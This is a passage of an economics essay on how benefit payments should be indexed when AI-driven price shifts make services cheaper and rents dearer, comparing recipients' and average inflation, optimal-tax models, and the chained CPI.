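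His hypothetical resembles the ten-year scenario, in which national income grows much faster than wages. Ferriere, Gruebener and Sachs (2025), who compare the United States in 1950 and 2010, provide some support for its direction. Their model accounts for how people's spending changes as they get richer. In it, rising inequality justifies more redistribution, but rising living standards cancel about 30 percent of the increase, because an extra dollar matters less to a poor household that already has the basics. That reduction would be hard to apply to a recipient who can afford plenty of software but not the rent.

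Hemel is persuasive about the choice of aim, but accuracy still matters once an aim is chosen. If a legislature wants the recipient to be able to buy the old basket, the correct payment is $1,100, not $900. His argument mainly rules out defending the $900 by saying that the average index is the most accurate measure of inflation.

He also points out that an index only determines what happens when the legislature does nothing, since Congress can pass a different increase whenever it likes. Legislators might choose a slow index because they expect voters to push their successors into raising benefits, or a fast one because they expect their successors to favour the rich. Such a choice relies on a prediction about future politics and needn't correspond to anything a statistician could measure. It becomes riskier when relative prices diverge quickly, because each year without legislation then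 costs recipients more.

### Who should choose the aim

If the aim is a value judgment, it matters who makes it. Grewal and colleagues argue that statisticians have been making it for over a century and that economic theory has made this harder to see. The Bureau's early indexes were meant to show the cost of keeping a working-class family in "decency and health", so someone had to decide what decency meant. Some of the decisions look bad now. For example, when the Bureau resumed collecting retail food prices in 1911, it chose shops that sold mainly to families of American, English, Irish, German or Scandinavian descent, the best-paid part of a segregated working class. The later idea of pricing a constant level of satisfaction seemed neutral because it took people's preferences as given, but Grewal and colleagues think it also left the index without any standard of what people need.

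Their alternative, which borrows from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, is that an index should measure the lowest cost of an achievement, such as eating an adequate diet. If rice becomes expensive and wheat doesn't, the cheapest adequate diet changes, and the index uses the cost of the new one. This improves the named-necessities aim considerably, because a payment can guarantee adequate housing without guaranteeing one particular flat. It allows for substitution without requiring anyone to measure satisfaction. People still have to agree on what counts as adequate, which is probably harder for housing than for nutrition.

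Grewal and colleagues want the Bureau to publish several indexes, each with a stated purpose. A political appointee or a board would set the purpose, advised by a council of unions, businesses, civil society groups and officials. Grewal and colleagues concede that well-funded groups tend to dominate consultations, and that politicians with several indexes to choose from may hand the choice back to the statisticians. Giving appointees a larger role in the index also risks political interference. In 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau after a weak jobs report, and Grewal and colleagues themselves say that statistical work shouldn't depend on the whims of the White House.

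The safest arrangement is probably for the legislature to write the aim into law and for the Bureau to collect the prices and do the calculation without interference. Recipients may not like the result even when the legislature acts openly, as Congress did when it barred revisions that would raise the cost of SNAP's food plan.

### Why transfers might not rise with the price of necessities

Some research on optimal taxation suggests that a payment needn't respond when necessities become more expensive, although the argument so far has assumed that it should. In this research, a government uses taxes and transfers to try to maximise the population's total satisfaction. The government can see what people earn but not what they could earn, so generous transfers to low earners may tempt high earners to work less and collect the transfers too.

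Gürer and Weichenrieder (2021), in *Pro-rich Inflation and Optimal Income Taxation*, apply this approach to a rise in the price of necessities. Everyone in their model needs the same minimum quantity γ of a necessity whose price is *p*. Someone who works *l* hours at wage *w* and receives a transfer *T* has income *y*. Leaving out the tax on earnings for simplicity, that person's satisfaction, apart from a constant, is

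$$U=\log(y-p\gamma)-\beta\log p-v\,l,\qquad y=wl+T$$

where *v* is the unpleasantness of an hour's work and β is the share of any money left after the minimum that goes on more of the necessity. One more hour of work adds *w*/(*y* − *p*γ) to satisfaction and subtracts *v*. A person who chooses hours freely works until the two are equal:

$$y-p\gamma=\frac{w}{v}$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the price. When *p* rises, the person works just enough extra hours to pay for the more expensive minimum and has as much left over as before. An extra dollar from the government is therefore worth the same to them, so the government has no reason to change the transfer. Gürer and Weichenrieder prove that the result still holds when the government sets the whole tax schedule and has to stop high earners from posing as low earners.

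The rent increase still hurts the poor more. If the minimum is the $600 home and its rent rises by $300, someone earning $30 an hour has to work 10 more hours a month, and someone earning $15 has to work 20. The government in this simple version isn't concerned about this difference, because an extra hour is equally unpleasant for everyone, however many hours they already work.

Gürer and Weichenrieder then assume that each additional hour of work is more unpleasant than the last, and simulate Germany, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic with the consumer prices of 1996 and 2017. Czech housing prices almost quadrupled between those years, while clothing became cheaper. Even so, the best transfer to a Czech household at the tenth percentile rises only from about €3,250 to €3,300 a year. That household works 1.6 percent more, and one at the ninetieth percentile works 1.0 percent more.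 The pattern is similar in the other two countries. In the simulations, the poor also lose a larger percentage of their satisfaction, but satisfaction has no natural zero, so comparing the extra hours is safer.

The simulation holds wages fixed while most prices rise, which makes the whole population poorer. Gürer and Weichenrieder are thinking partly of imported energy, where the extra money goes abroad and the government can't recover it. Rent is usually somebody's income in the same country, so the government could pay for higher benefits with the land tax that Korinek and Stiglitz suggest, but the model doesn't include that possibility.

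### People who cannot work more

The conclusion also depends on recipients being able to work longer hours, and many can't. The recipient with a $1,000 payment and no earnings used to have $400 left after rent and now has $100. In the model, an extra dollar adds 1/(*y* − *p*γ) to satisfaction, so it is now worth four times as much to this person, while its value to someone who can work longer hours hasn't changed.

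Gürer and Weichenrieder don't include people who can't work, but it is easy to add a group whom the government can identify, such as the very old. The government should increase their payment until one more dollar adds as much satisfaction as it costs taxpayers to provide. Call that cost α:

$$\frac{1}{T-p\gamma}=\alpha\quad\Rightarrow\quad T=p\gamma+\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

In the simple version, α depends on wages, the mix of high and low earners and how unpleasant work is, but not on the price of necessities. The payment should therefore rise by the full increase in the cost of the minimum, here from $1,000 to $1,300. The fall in service prices doesn't reduce it, because with logarithmic satisfaction a leftover dollar buys more services but adds the same satisfaction as before. If extra hours become steadily more unpleasant for the taxpayers, α goes up and the payment should rise by somewhat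 less. Readers shouldn't rely much on the exact figure, but the theory that supports leaving a worker's transfer unchanged also supports a large increase for somebody who can't work.

People who have lost their jobs to AI are in between. They may be healthy and willing to work, but if nobody will hire them at the old wage, they can't get the extra hours at that wage. At $5 an hour, covering a $300 rent increase takes 60 hours a month. Gürer and Weichenrieder warn that inflexible labour markets may need a more active tax policy. They also note that a fall in low earners' wages, unlike a rise in prices, makes more redistribution optimal, because less output is lost when transfers discourage them from working. If AI lowers their wages while rents rise, the lower wages are a reason for larger transfers even in a model where the higher rents are not.

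Their result therefore fits the earned income tax credit better than most other programmes, since some of its recipients can choose to work more. It fits SSI and retirement pensions badly.

The model also assumes that everyone has the same needs. Under that assumption, a theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz implies that the government can do all its redistribution through the income tax, without subsidising particular goods. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can remain true when tastes differ, but only if three conditions all hold. In a special case with a single good, the best policy may include means-tested subsidies or providing the good directly. That gives some support to the named-necessities aim, for example where people with low earning power also tend to need more heating or a flat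 without stairs.

### When redistribution changes prices

Gürer and Weichenrieder's model takes prices as given, so transfers don't affect them. Xavier Jaravel and Alan Olivi let prices respond in *Prices, non-homotheticities, and optimal taxation* (2022). They start from evidence that larger markets tend to have lower prices, because more demand attracts competitors and pays for innovation. When the government gives more to poor households, they buy more necessities. Producers of necessities then innovate more and charge less, so each dollar of transfer buys more, which makes more redistribution worthwhile. Jaravel and Olivi's earlier paper, *Optimal Taxation and Demand-Led Productivity* (2019), describes a similar feedback loop through hours of work, since taxes affect how much people work and therefore how much they earn and can buy.

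Jaravel and Olivi compare an economy in which rich and poor divide their spending in the same way with one that matches actual American spending. In the second economy, the best tax rates at the bottom of the income distribution are 12 percentage points higher, and the real incomes of poorer households are 35 percent higher. In models like this, high tax rates at the bottom largely represent the withdrawal of a generous transfer as people earn more.

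In Jaravel and Olivi's model, the best tax system redistributes more when necessities get cheaper and less when they get more expensive. It therefore amplifies the effect of prices on the poor instead of offsetting it, so a rise in rent is a reason to lower payments rather than raise them. Since American inflation has been lower for the goods that richer people favour, they conclude that redistribution should be lower than it would be without that difference.

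The reasoning is that a dollar moved to a poor household achieves less when the things it buys are expensive. That makes sense for a government that wants the largest total satisfaction from its budget, but much less for one that has promised recipients a home, because keeping that promise takes more dollars when each dollar buys less housing. Anyone who uses the model to argue against indexing therefore assumes that the aim is to maximize total satisfaction, which isn't one of the four aims in the table.

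The helpful part of the loop also requires producers who can expand and innovate. Providers of AI services can generally do both, so larger payments could make those services cheaper still. Housing in a crowded city is hard to expand because land is limited, so larger payments are likely to push rents up. Higher benefits could therefore reduce the recipient's $200 bill for services but increase the $900 rent.

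## Choosing whose spending sets the weights

A government that wants to keep the old basket affordable still has to decide whose basket to price. An ordinary CPI is weighted by the combined spending of all consumers, so richer households count for more because they spend more. In the United States, the lowest-income fifth of urban households accounts for about 11 percent of the spending behind the index, and the highest-income fifth accounts for about 33 percent. A benefit tied to that index therefore follows the budgets of well-off households more closely than the budgets of the people who receive it.

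### Counting dollars or counting households

Write *I* for a household's own fixed-basket index and *X* for its total spending, with the subscript *h* marking the household. The usual CPI weights each household's index by its share of all spending:

$$I_{\text{plutocratic}}=\sum_h \frac{X_h}{\sum_k X_k}\,I_h$$

Economists call this a plutocratic index, because a household that spends $8,000 a month counts eight times as much as one that spends $1,000. A democratic index counts each of the *N* households equally:

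$$I_{\text{democratic}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_h I_h$$

The two differ by the covariance between spending and inflation, divided by average spending:

$$I_{\text{plutocratic}}-I_{\text{democratic}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X_h,\,I_h)}{\bar X}$$

If big spenders face the same inflation as everyone else on average, the covariance between spending and inflation is zero and the weighting makes no difference, however unequal the society. If prices rise faster for households that spend little, the plutocratic index is lower than the democratic one.

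The National Research Council's panel thought a plutocratic index might well suit a general measure of inflation, and that national output statistics needed one. For benefits, it found a democratic index "clearly preferable" because it gives each household's preferences equal importance. But the panel expected reweighting broad categories to make only a modest difference. It saw a persuasive case for switching only if research found significant differences and showed that a democratic index was feasible.

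### The recipient's index in the ten-year scenario

The earlier example gave the recipient only two goods to keep the arithmetic simple, but the ten-year scenario has five groups of prices. The recipient in the table below still lives on $1,000 a month, with a budget that covers all five. The last column multiplies the difference in budget shares by the change in price.

| | Price ratio after ten years | Recipient's share (%) | Average share (%) | Contribution to the gap (points) |
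|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1.5 | 40 | 25 | 7.5 |
| Energy | 1.4 | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Food | 1.1 | 15 | 10 | 0.5 |
| AI-exposed services | 0.5 | 15 | 35 | 10.0 |
| Other goods | 0.9 | 20 | 25 | 0.5 |

The two fixed-basket indexes are

$$I_{\text{recipient}}=0.40(1.5)+0.10(1.4)+0.15(1.1)+0.15(0.5)+0.20(0.9)=1.160$$

$$I_{\text{average}}=0.25(1.5)+0.05(1.4)+0.10(1.1)+0.35(0.5)+0.25(0.9)=0.955$$

A payment tied to the average index falls to $955, while the recipient's old basket costs $1,160, so the payment buys 82 percent of that basket. Almost half of the 20.5-point gap comes from AI-exposed services, more than comes from rising rent. The recipient hardly buys these services, but their falling prices pull the average down.

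A no-cut floor would keep the payment at $1,000, enough to buy 86 percent of the basket, but general inflation would remove that help. If every price ends about 28 percent higher than in the table, which means average inflation of about 2 percent a year, the payment rises to $1,220 and the floor has no effect. The old basket then costs $1,482, and the recipient can again afford 82 percent of it. As in the two-good example, the relative shortfall is unchanged.

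Democratic weighting alone closes little of this gap. Suppose one household in five spends like this recipient, average spending across all households is $4,000 a month, and the other households are all alike. Recipients then account for 5 percent of total spending, and the other households' index must be about 0.944 for the spending-weighted average to be 0.955. Counting households equally gives 0.2 × 1.160 + 0.8 × 0.944, or 0.987. The payment would be $987, which is $32 more than before but still $173 short. To reach $1,160, the government needs a group index, weighted by recipients' own spending.

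### American indexes for older people and for income groups

In 1987 Congress told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to develop a price index for older people. The index, now called the R-CPI-E, covers households in which the main respondent or a spouse is at least 62. It has usually risen slightly faster than the CPI-W. *The experimental consumer price index for elderly Americans (CPI-E)* (Stewart 2008) attributes its faster growth from 1982 to 2007 mainly to medical care and shelter, which take a larger share of older people's spending.

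Between January 1985 and January 2025, the older people's index rose by about 221 percent and the CPI-W by about 197 percent, according to My Federal Retirement's *Federal Retiree COLAs Could Be Higher Under Different Inflation Index, Report Says* (2026). A benefit that followed the older people's index throughout would have ended up about 8 percent larger than one that followed the CPI-W. The difference is a little under 0.2 percentage points a year, and the Social Security Administration's *Detailed Single Year Tables* assume about the same difference in future. For 2026, the older people's index would have raised benefits by 3.0 percent instead of 2.8 percent, or about $4 more a month for the average retired worker.

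Some of the historical difference may be a measurement error. The National Research Council noted a widespread belief that the CPI had overstated the rise in medical prices, and medical care accounted for most of the gap it examined. An index for older people can also rise more slowly than the CPI-W. The Congressional Research Service's *A Hypothetical Social Security Cost-of-Living Adjustment* (2024) lists six years since 1986 in which such an index would have produced a smaller increase, including 2021 and 2022, when inflation was at its highest in decades. If AI makes medical care cheaper, pensioners could lose by switching to an index for older people.

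The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *R-CPI-I and R-C-CPI-I Homepage* offers research price indexes for fifths of households ranked by income, adjusted for household size. From 2006 to 2023, prices rose by 2.66 percent a year for the bottom fifth and 2.38 percent for the top fifth. The official index for all urban consumers rose by 2.48 percent, closest to the 2.46 percent for the second-richest fifth, as expected of an index that gives more weight to households that spend more. Inflation for the bottom fifth was 1.4 points higher than for the top fifth in August 2008, but slightly lower for most of 2015 and 2016.

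### Why national-accounts prices show smaller gaps

Gindelsky and Martin (2025), in *Rethinking Inflation Heterogeneity*, find much less inequality with a different set of prices. They use the price index for personal consumption expenditures, part of the national accounts, the statistics behind GDP. The index covers more than people pay out of pocket, including care bought for patients by Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, and banking services that carry no visible fee. Gindelsky and Martin matched income data with spending data to work out each income group's budget shares, then applied those shares to the same list of national prices.

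From 2000 to 2023, inflation measured this way was 2.28 percent a year for the bottom fifth, 2.15 percent for the second-richest fifth and 2.21 percent for the top fifth. The largest difference between any two groups was 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.29 in the CPI version.

Financial services and insurance explain most of the contrast. They make up 11.0 percent of the top fifth's spending and 4.5 percent of the bottom fifth's, and their prices rose by 3.4 percent a year, compared with 2.2 percent for all consumption. Much of this category is a statistical estimate. When a bank pays depositors less interest than it charges borrowers, national accountants treat part of the difference as payment for running depositors' accounts. People with large balances are counted as buying more of this service, so a rise in its estimated price adds more to their measured inflation.

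The timing fits that explanation. Between 2000 and 2012, prices rose by about 31 percent for the poorest tenth and 27 percent for the richest tenth, and petrol, food and housing accounted for most of the gap. Between 2012 and 2023, those categories still pushed up the poorest tenth's relative inflation, but financial services more than offset their effect.

Gindelsky and Martin also recalculate their index step by step until it matches the CPI version. Subtracting their figures for the top fifth from those for the bottom fifth shows how much each step adds to the gap.

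| Annual inflation, 2000–2023 (%) | Bottom fifth | Top fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-accounts index | 2.28 | 2.21 | 0.07 |
| Ranking households by survey income | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Using the CPI's formula | +0.12 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| Covering the same items as the CPI | −0.08 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Weights and other differences | +0.38 | +0.38 | 0.00 |
| CPI version | 2.76 | 2.47 | 0.29 |

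Coverage matters most, as they say, but the definition of who is poor also adds 0.10 points, more than the whole gap in their own index. Their preferred measure counts Medicare and Medicaid as income, so a sick person with little cash can rank well above the bottom.

This is good evidence against the view that poor Americans have long faced much higher inflation than rich ones. It is less useful for deciding how to index a cash benefit. A recipient doesn't pay for Medicaid out of the benefit, and an estimated charge for bank services doesn't reduce what is left for rent. The CPI's narrower coverage is probably more suitable for that purpose, and by that measure the bottom fifth's inflation exceeded the average by 0.22 points a year. The convergence since 2012 may not last, because AI could make banking and insurance cheaper, and the same budget shares would then widen the gap again.

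### Britain and Australia

Britain's Office for National Statistics publishes Household Costs Indices, which count the households in each group equally. They also include costs that the British CPI leaves out, such as mortgage interest and council tax, a local tax on homes. The agency uses the second and ninth tenths of the income distribution to represent low- and high-income households, because spending in the bottom and top tenths can be unusual.

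In the year to September 2026, costs rose by 4.1 percent for low-income households and 3.7 percent for high-income ones. In June, the annual rate had been slightly higher for high-income households, at 2.8 percent compared with 2.7 percent. Most of the change came from energy. The regulator raised its cap on household energy prices in July, adding about 13 percent to a typical bill. By September, energy was contributing 0.46 percentage points to low-income inflation and 0.24 to high-income inflation.

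Comparing low-income inflation with the CPI can overstate how much more inflation low-income households face than others, because the low-income figure also covers a wider list of costs. The Royal Statistical Society's *Renters and low-income households suffer most from inflation* (2025) made this comparison for June 2025, with low-income inflation at 4.1 percent and the CPI at 3.6 percent. In September 2026, low-income inflation was 4.1 percent and the CPI was 3.5 percent, but the Household Costs Index for all households was 3.9 percent. Only 0.2 points of that 0.6-point gap came from low-income households having different costs from other households.

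Income may also be the wrong way to divide people. Coles (2026), in *Homeowners with mortgages hit hardest by inflation over five years*, reports that costs rose by 33.9 percent for low earners and 33.6 percent for high earners over the five years to March 2026. Over the same period, they rose by 37.6 percent for people with a mortgage and 30.7 percent for private renters. Higher interest rates had raised mortgage payments. If AI raises rents instead, renters could face the larger increase, but an index for low-income households would still average them with people who own their homes outright.

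Australia groups households by their main source of income, which comes closer to what a benefit programme needs. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Selected Living Cost Indexes, Australia methodology* (2026) describes separate indexes for employees, age pensioners, recipients of other government payments and retirees who live on their own savings, and a combined index for the two groups that receive government payments. Within each group, households that spend more still have more influence on the index's weights.

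The gaps have been larger in Australia than in the United States, at least over short periods. In 2025 living costs rose by 4.1 to 4.2 percent for households on government payments and by 2.3 percent for employees, according to SBS News. Electricity rebates had run out in two states, which raised costs for pensioners and other recipients, while falling mortgage interest helped employees. The combined index for pensioners and beneficiaries rose faster than the CPI in the six months to June, by 2.7 percent compared with 1.6 percent, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Living costs rise for all household types*. It rose more slowly than the CPI over the next six months, by 1.4 percent compared with 1.9 percent, according to the agency's *Living costs increase across all household types*.

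None of these gaps stays close to the scenario's for long. In the scenario, the recipient's index outpaces the average by about 2 percent a year for a decade, roughly ten times the long-run difference in the American data. Both factors in the two-good formula widen the scenario's gap. Prices diverge much more than they have in the past, and the recipient is a renter with an unusually tight budget. In Gindelsky and Martin's data, housing and utilities take 20.0 percent of spending in the bottom fifth and 17.3 percent in the top fifth. These shares are close partly because the national accounts treat owners as paying rent to themselves. With those shares, a 50 percent rise in all housing costs would open a gap of only about 1.4 points between the two groups. An index for the bottom fifth would therefore probably protect the scenario's recipient only in part.

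### Shared prices and small samples

Most group indexes change the weights but not the prices. The American index for older people, for instance, uses the same cities, shops, products and prices as the index for everyone. It therefore applies the same change in shoe prices to a pensioner and a young lawyer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *R-CPI-E Homepage* warns that the index probably understates older people's use of senior discounts. Australia uses separate prices for a few items whose prices are known to differ, such as subsidised bus fares and medicines for older people.

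The error from shared prices is the recipient's budget share for each item, multiplied by the difference between the price ratio the recipient faces and the average one:

$$\text{error}=\sum_i s^{R}_i\,(r^{R}_i-r_i)$$

If the cheapest flats in the scenario go up by 60 percent while rents on average go up by 50, the recipient's true index is 4 points higher than 1.160. If the services the recipient buys are mostly done in person and fall in price by 20 percent instead of 50, that adds another 4.5 points, bringing the index to 1.245. Studies that use barcode data, which record what each household paid, tend to find wider gaps than reweighting does, but the data cover only a limited range of products and leave out rent.

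The National Research Council's panel saw no reason to index benefits to an index that changed only the spending weights, because older people may also buy different varieties and shop in different places, and no database could show how much this mattered. That was sensible when reweighting changed the result by 0.3 or 0.4 points a year. It is less convincing in the scenario, where reweighting corrects an error of 20 points and leaves one of perhaps 8. A government that waited for perfect price data would leave the 20-point error uncorrected in the meantime.

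Weights for small groups are also less reliable. Only about a fifth of households in the American spending survey count as older. In 2021, 14 percent of the combinations of item and area that statisticians normally price had no recorded spending for the bottom income fifth, compared with 1 percent for the whole urban population. The Bureau fills these gaps with data from wider regions, a procedure it calls smoothing.

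A sampling error that barely affects the index in an ordinary year matters more when prices diverge. Suppose the survey puts the recipient's rent share at 38 percent instead of 40 and the share of AI-exposed services at 17 percent instead of 15. If rents rise 1 percent faster than service prices, the index is wrong by 0.02 points. In the scenario, the price ratios for rent and services end up 1.0 apart, so the error is 2 points, or $20 a month on a $1,000 payment. A larger sample of recipients would therefore be more useful in a decade of diverging prices than it has been so far.

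The surveys also run late. Britain's statisticians could not update the Household Costs Indices weights for 2026 because survey processing was delayed, so the September figures use the 2025 weights. Australia's group weights still combine more recent national spending totals with a household survey from 2015–16, which predates today's AI subscriptions. The country's statistics agency has postponed the next update to March 2027.

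### How many groups should have their own index

Once a government accepts that recipients have their own inflation rate, each group of recipients can ask for its own index. Australia's figures show that the request may be reasonable. Housing makes up 25.0 percent of spending among recipients of working-age and other non-pension payments and 18.5 percent among age pensioners, while health makes up 4.3 percent and 12.4 percent, respectively. The combined index gives housing a weight of 21.9 percent, which matches neither group. If housing costs rose by half, that would add over 3 percentage points more to the first group's index than to the pensioners' index.

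Statisticians can keep splitting households into narrower groups, but each split shrinks the sample even as it makes the households in a group more alike. The Office for National Statistics' *Household Cost Indices for UK household groups by children status* (September 2026), published in response to a request, splits households by income and by whether they have children.

The National Research Council found no abstract rule for limiting the number of group indexes, but it suggested a workable one, that a group should have its own index for adjusting benefits only if a programme is aimed at that group. By this test SSI could have its own index, but Social Security would not have separate indexes for pensioners who rent and pensioners who own their homes. The panel also worried that many official indexes would confuse the public. It accepted research indexes, provided the agency labelled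 them clearly.

By the panel's test, the American index for older people is an imperfect fit for Social Security. Most of the disabled workers and deceased workers' children who receive benefits are under 62, and many people over 62 have not yet claimed. An index of recipients' spending would fit better than one based on age. For income support, it should probably also give each recipient equal weight, because otherwise a pensioner with a large private income would influence the index more than one who lives on the benefit.

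Politicians have mostly treated the choice as a way to raise benefits. The Congressional Research Service lists twelve bills from the 2023–24 Congress that would have used the older people's index for Social Security or required an official version of it, and none became law. *The CPI-E*, from the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare, argues for the change because the CPI-W measures the spending of people with jobs. The point is fair, but few groups would campaign for a more accurate index that lowered their benefits. In Britain, inflation in September 2026 was 3.7 percent for retired households and 3.9 percent for other households.

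A Senate bill described by Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, would avoid the problem by paying the higher of the increases in the CPI-W and the older people's index. Australia uses a similar comparison for its pensions. But a payment set this way can outgrow both indexes. If one index rises by 3 percent and then 1 percent, and the other by 1 percent and then 3 percent, each has risen 4.0 percent after two years, while the payment has risen 6.1 percent. Legislators may want to give pensioners that extra money, but it doesn't reflect anybody's cost of living.

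A group index protects only against price changes that happen after it is adopted. Suppose the government in the scenario keeps the average index for ten years, the payment falls to $955, and the government then switches to a perfect index of recipients' costs. From then on, the payment keeps pace with the cost of the old basket but covers only 82 percent of it. Covering the full cost would take a separate increase of about 21 percent, which no index would produce on its own.

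## Choosing a formula when prices move far apart

In the ten-year scenario, the recipient's old basket would cost $1,160. The old standard of living would probably cost a little less, because hardly anyone would keep buying the same things after prices had moved that far apart. How much less depends on how readily recipients give up living space, heating and food for cheap services.

### The cost of a standard of living

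Write *E*(*u*, *p*) for the expenditure function, the least a household can spend at prices *p* and still reach the standard of living *u*. A cost-of-living index divides this least spending at new prices by the least spending at old prices:

$$I(u)=\frac{E(u,\,p^1)}{E(u,\,p^0)}$$

"Standard of living" here means only how well a household's purchases satisfy its preferences. It leaves out health, crime and the weather.

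The fixed-basket index is an upper bound on this index. Suppose the recipient originally bought the basket *q*⁰ and reached the standard *u*⁰. Buying the same basket at the new prices would restore that standard, so the cheapest way of reaching it can't cost more:

$$E(u^0,\,p^1)\le\sum_i p_i^1 q_i^0$$

Dividing both sides by the recipient's original spending gives a cost-of-living index on the left and the fixed-basket index on the right. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) adds the condition that nothing else, such as the quality of the goods, has changed. The two indexes differ only when relative prices change and people substitute.

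### Three answers for one recipient

A recipient who never substitutes needs the whole $1,160. A common alternative assumption is that people keep their budget shares constant, so that this recipient spends 40 percent on rent whatever happens to rents. The cost-of-living index is then a geometric average of the price ratios, with the budget shares as exponents:

$$1.5^{0.40}\times1.4^{0.10}\times1.1^{0.15}\times0.5^{0.15}\times0.9^{0.20}=1.089$$

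That gives a payment of $1,089, of which $436 goes on rent. The old home now costs $600, so the recipient has to move to one that is 27 percent smaller. Under this calculation, the recipient is no worse off because they can now buy more than twice as many services, but that is hard to believe if they were already living in one room.

Stone–Geary preferences are more realistic. A household with these preferences first buys a minimum quantity γ of each good, its committed purchases, and then divides the remaining money in fixed proportions β:

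$$U=\sum_i \beta_i\log(q_i-\gamma_i),\qquad E(u,p)=\sum_i p_i\gamma_i+u\prod_i p_i^{\beta_i}$$

The *u* in the expenditure function measures the same standard of living as *U*, but on a different scale. The first term is the cost of the committed purchases, which allow no substitution. The second is the cost of everything else. Suppose $600 of the recipient's original $1,000 was committed, as follows:

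| | Committed, old prices ($) | Committed, new prices ($) | Share of remaining money (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 320 | 480 | 20 |
| Energy | 80 | 112 | 5 |
| Food | 120 | 132 | 7.5 |
| AI-exposed services | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Other goods | 50 | 45 | 37.5 |
| Total | 600 | 784 | 100 |

The committed purchases now cost $784. The other $400 went mostly on things that have become cheaper. The geometric average of the price ratios, using the last column as exponents, is 0.867, so an equally good mix now costs $347. The payment must be $1,131, which makes the index 1.131.

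| Assumption | Index | Size of home | Services bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitution | 1.160 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Committed purchases | 1.131 | 8% smaller | 59% more |
| Constant budget shares | 1.089 | 27% smaller | 118% more |

The committed amounts are invented, and the index depends on them. If the recipient can't give up any living space, so that the whole $400 of rent is committed, the index is 1.146. It is still below 1.160 because the recipient can buy slightly less food and energy and more services. All these differences are small compared with the $205 error the government makes by using the average household's basket instead of the recipient's.

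### Formulas that use two baskets

A statistical agency can't observe anybody's committed purchases. It could estimate them from data on how spending responds to prices and incomes, but the National Research Council's panel advised against doing this routinely. Such estimates depend on judgments that others can challenge, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would struggle to defend an index built on them.

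The usual solution is to look at what people buy both before and after the price change. Pricing the new basket at both sets of prices gives the Paasche index. Pricing the old basket, as in the fixed-basket index used so far, gives the Laspeyres index. The Fisher index is the square root of their product. The Törnqvist index is a geometric average whose exponents are the mean of the old and new budget shares:

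$$I_{F}=\sqrt{I_L\,I_P},\qquad I_{T}=\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i^1}{p_i^0}\right)^{\frac{1}{2}(s_i^0+s_i^1)}$$

Suppose the recipient with committed purchases gets the right payment, $1,131. The basket they now choose would have cost $1,035 at the old prices, so the Paasche index is 1.093. The Fisher index is then 1.126 and the Törnqvist index is 1.130, both within half a percent of the exact answer, 1.131. Neither formula requires data on which purchases are committed.

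Economists call these formulas superlative because each exactly matches the cost of living for a class of preferences flexible enough to approximate many others. Wu (2025), in *International Comparisons*, tested superlative and other formulas on price differences between countries. He used people's purchases to work out the range in which a true cost-of-living index could lie. Superlative indexes fell inside that range more often than the others, and the average error was modest for every formula he tested.

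### The dispute over the chained CPI

The chained CPI, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics has published since 2002, uses the Törnqvist formula. The Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Chained Consumer Price Index* describes how the Bureau builds it in two stages. The Bureau first averages prices within each of 7,776 combinations of item and area, such as apples in Chicago. Both the ordinary and the chained CPI use a geometric average at this stage, which allows for some switching between kinds of apple. When the Bureau then combines the 7,776 results, the ordinary CPI holds quantities fixed, while the chained CPI uses each month's spending and so picks up a switch from pork to beef.

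Official estimates put the gap between chained and ordinary versions of the CPI at about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year. The Bureau found that the chained CPI rose about 0.2 points a year more slowly than the ordinary CPI from 2001 to 2023. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2024) puts the gap at about 0.25 points since 2001 and expects it to continue. The Social Security Administration's *Summary of Provisions That Would Change the Social Security Program* assumes that a chained version of the CPI-W would lower the yearly adjustment by about 0.3 points. According to Hemel, the chained index rose 37.3 percent from December 1999 to December 2016, while the ordinary index rose 43.5 percent. A benefit that followed the chained index would have ended that period about 4 percent smaller than one that followed the ordinary index.

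Such small differences add up to a lot of money. CBO estimated that a switch in January 2026 would reduce Social Security spending by $204.2 billion through 2034, and the federal deficit by $278.0 billion if other programmes switched too. Spending on food benefits would rise by $4.5 billion, because SNAP pays more to people whose other income is lower. According to the Social Security Administration, switching in December 2027 would close 15 percent of the programme's long-range shortfall. New retirees would lose little, but the losses would grow each year. At 0.25 points a year, someone who has drawn a pension for 25 years would get about 6 percent less than under the present rule.

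Supporters of the switch, including the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits, argue that the chained CPI is more accurate, an argument Hemel rejects. President Obama proposed the chained CPI for Social Security in his 2014 budget, then dropped it after strong opposition, much of it from his own party. In a 2012 letter, hundreds of economists had agreed that the adjustment should accurately reflect how inflation affects beneficiaries but disputed that the chained CPI would do this. Hemel points out that the chained CPI tracks the spending of all urban consumers, including people far above subsistence.

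Supporters seem to be right that the formula is better, and opponents seem to be right that it is applied to the wrong household. In the scenario, the recipient needs $1,131, but a payment tied to the average household's old basket falls to $955. If that household keeps its budget shares constant, the Törnqvist index is 0.868, and a payment tied to it falls to $868. Changing the formula but not the household therefore moves the payment further from what the recipient needs, by roughly 0.9 percentage points a year, or almost four times the gap that CBO expects. The same formula gives almost exactly the right payment when it is applied to the recipient's own spending.

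The Bureau needs 10 to 12 months to collect the spending data for the final chained index, so it publishes preliminary figures first. Revisions to the twelve-month change have generally been 0.2 points or less, which is about as large as the gap. A benefit rule would have to either use the preliminary figures and correct errors later, or wait for the final ones.

### Old weights matter more than the formula

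Most of the gap between the two indexes may come from old spending weights rather than the Törnqvist formula. Kurtzon (2017), in *How Much Does Formula vs. Chaining Matter for a Cost-of-Living Index?*, turned the ordinary CPI into the chained one step by step, using data from December 1999 to December 2009. Replacing the old spending weights with current ones, while keeping an ordinary average, removed 86 percent of the difference. Switching to a geometric average removed only another 2 percent. Prices change so little in one month that the type of average hardly matters, but in those years the Bureau held quantities fixed for about 36 months on average.

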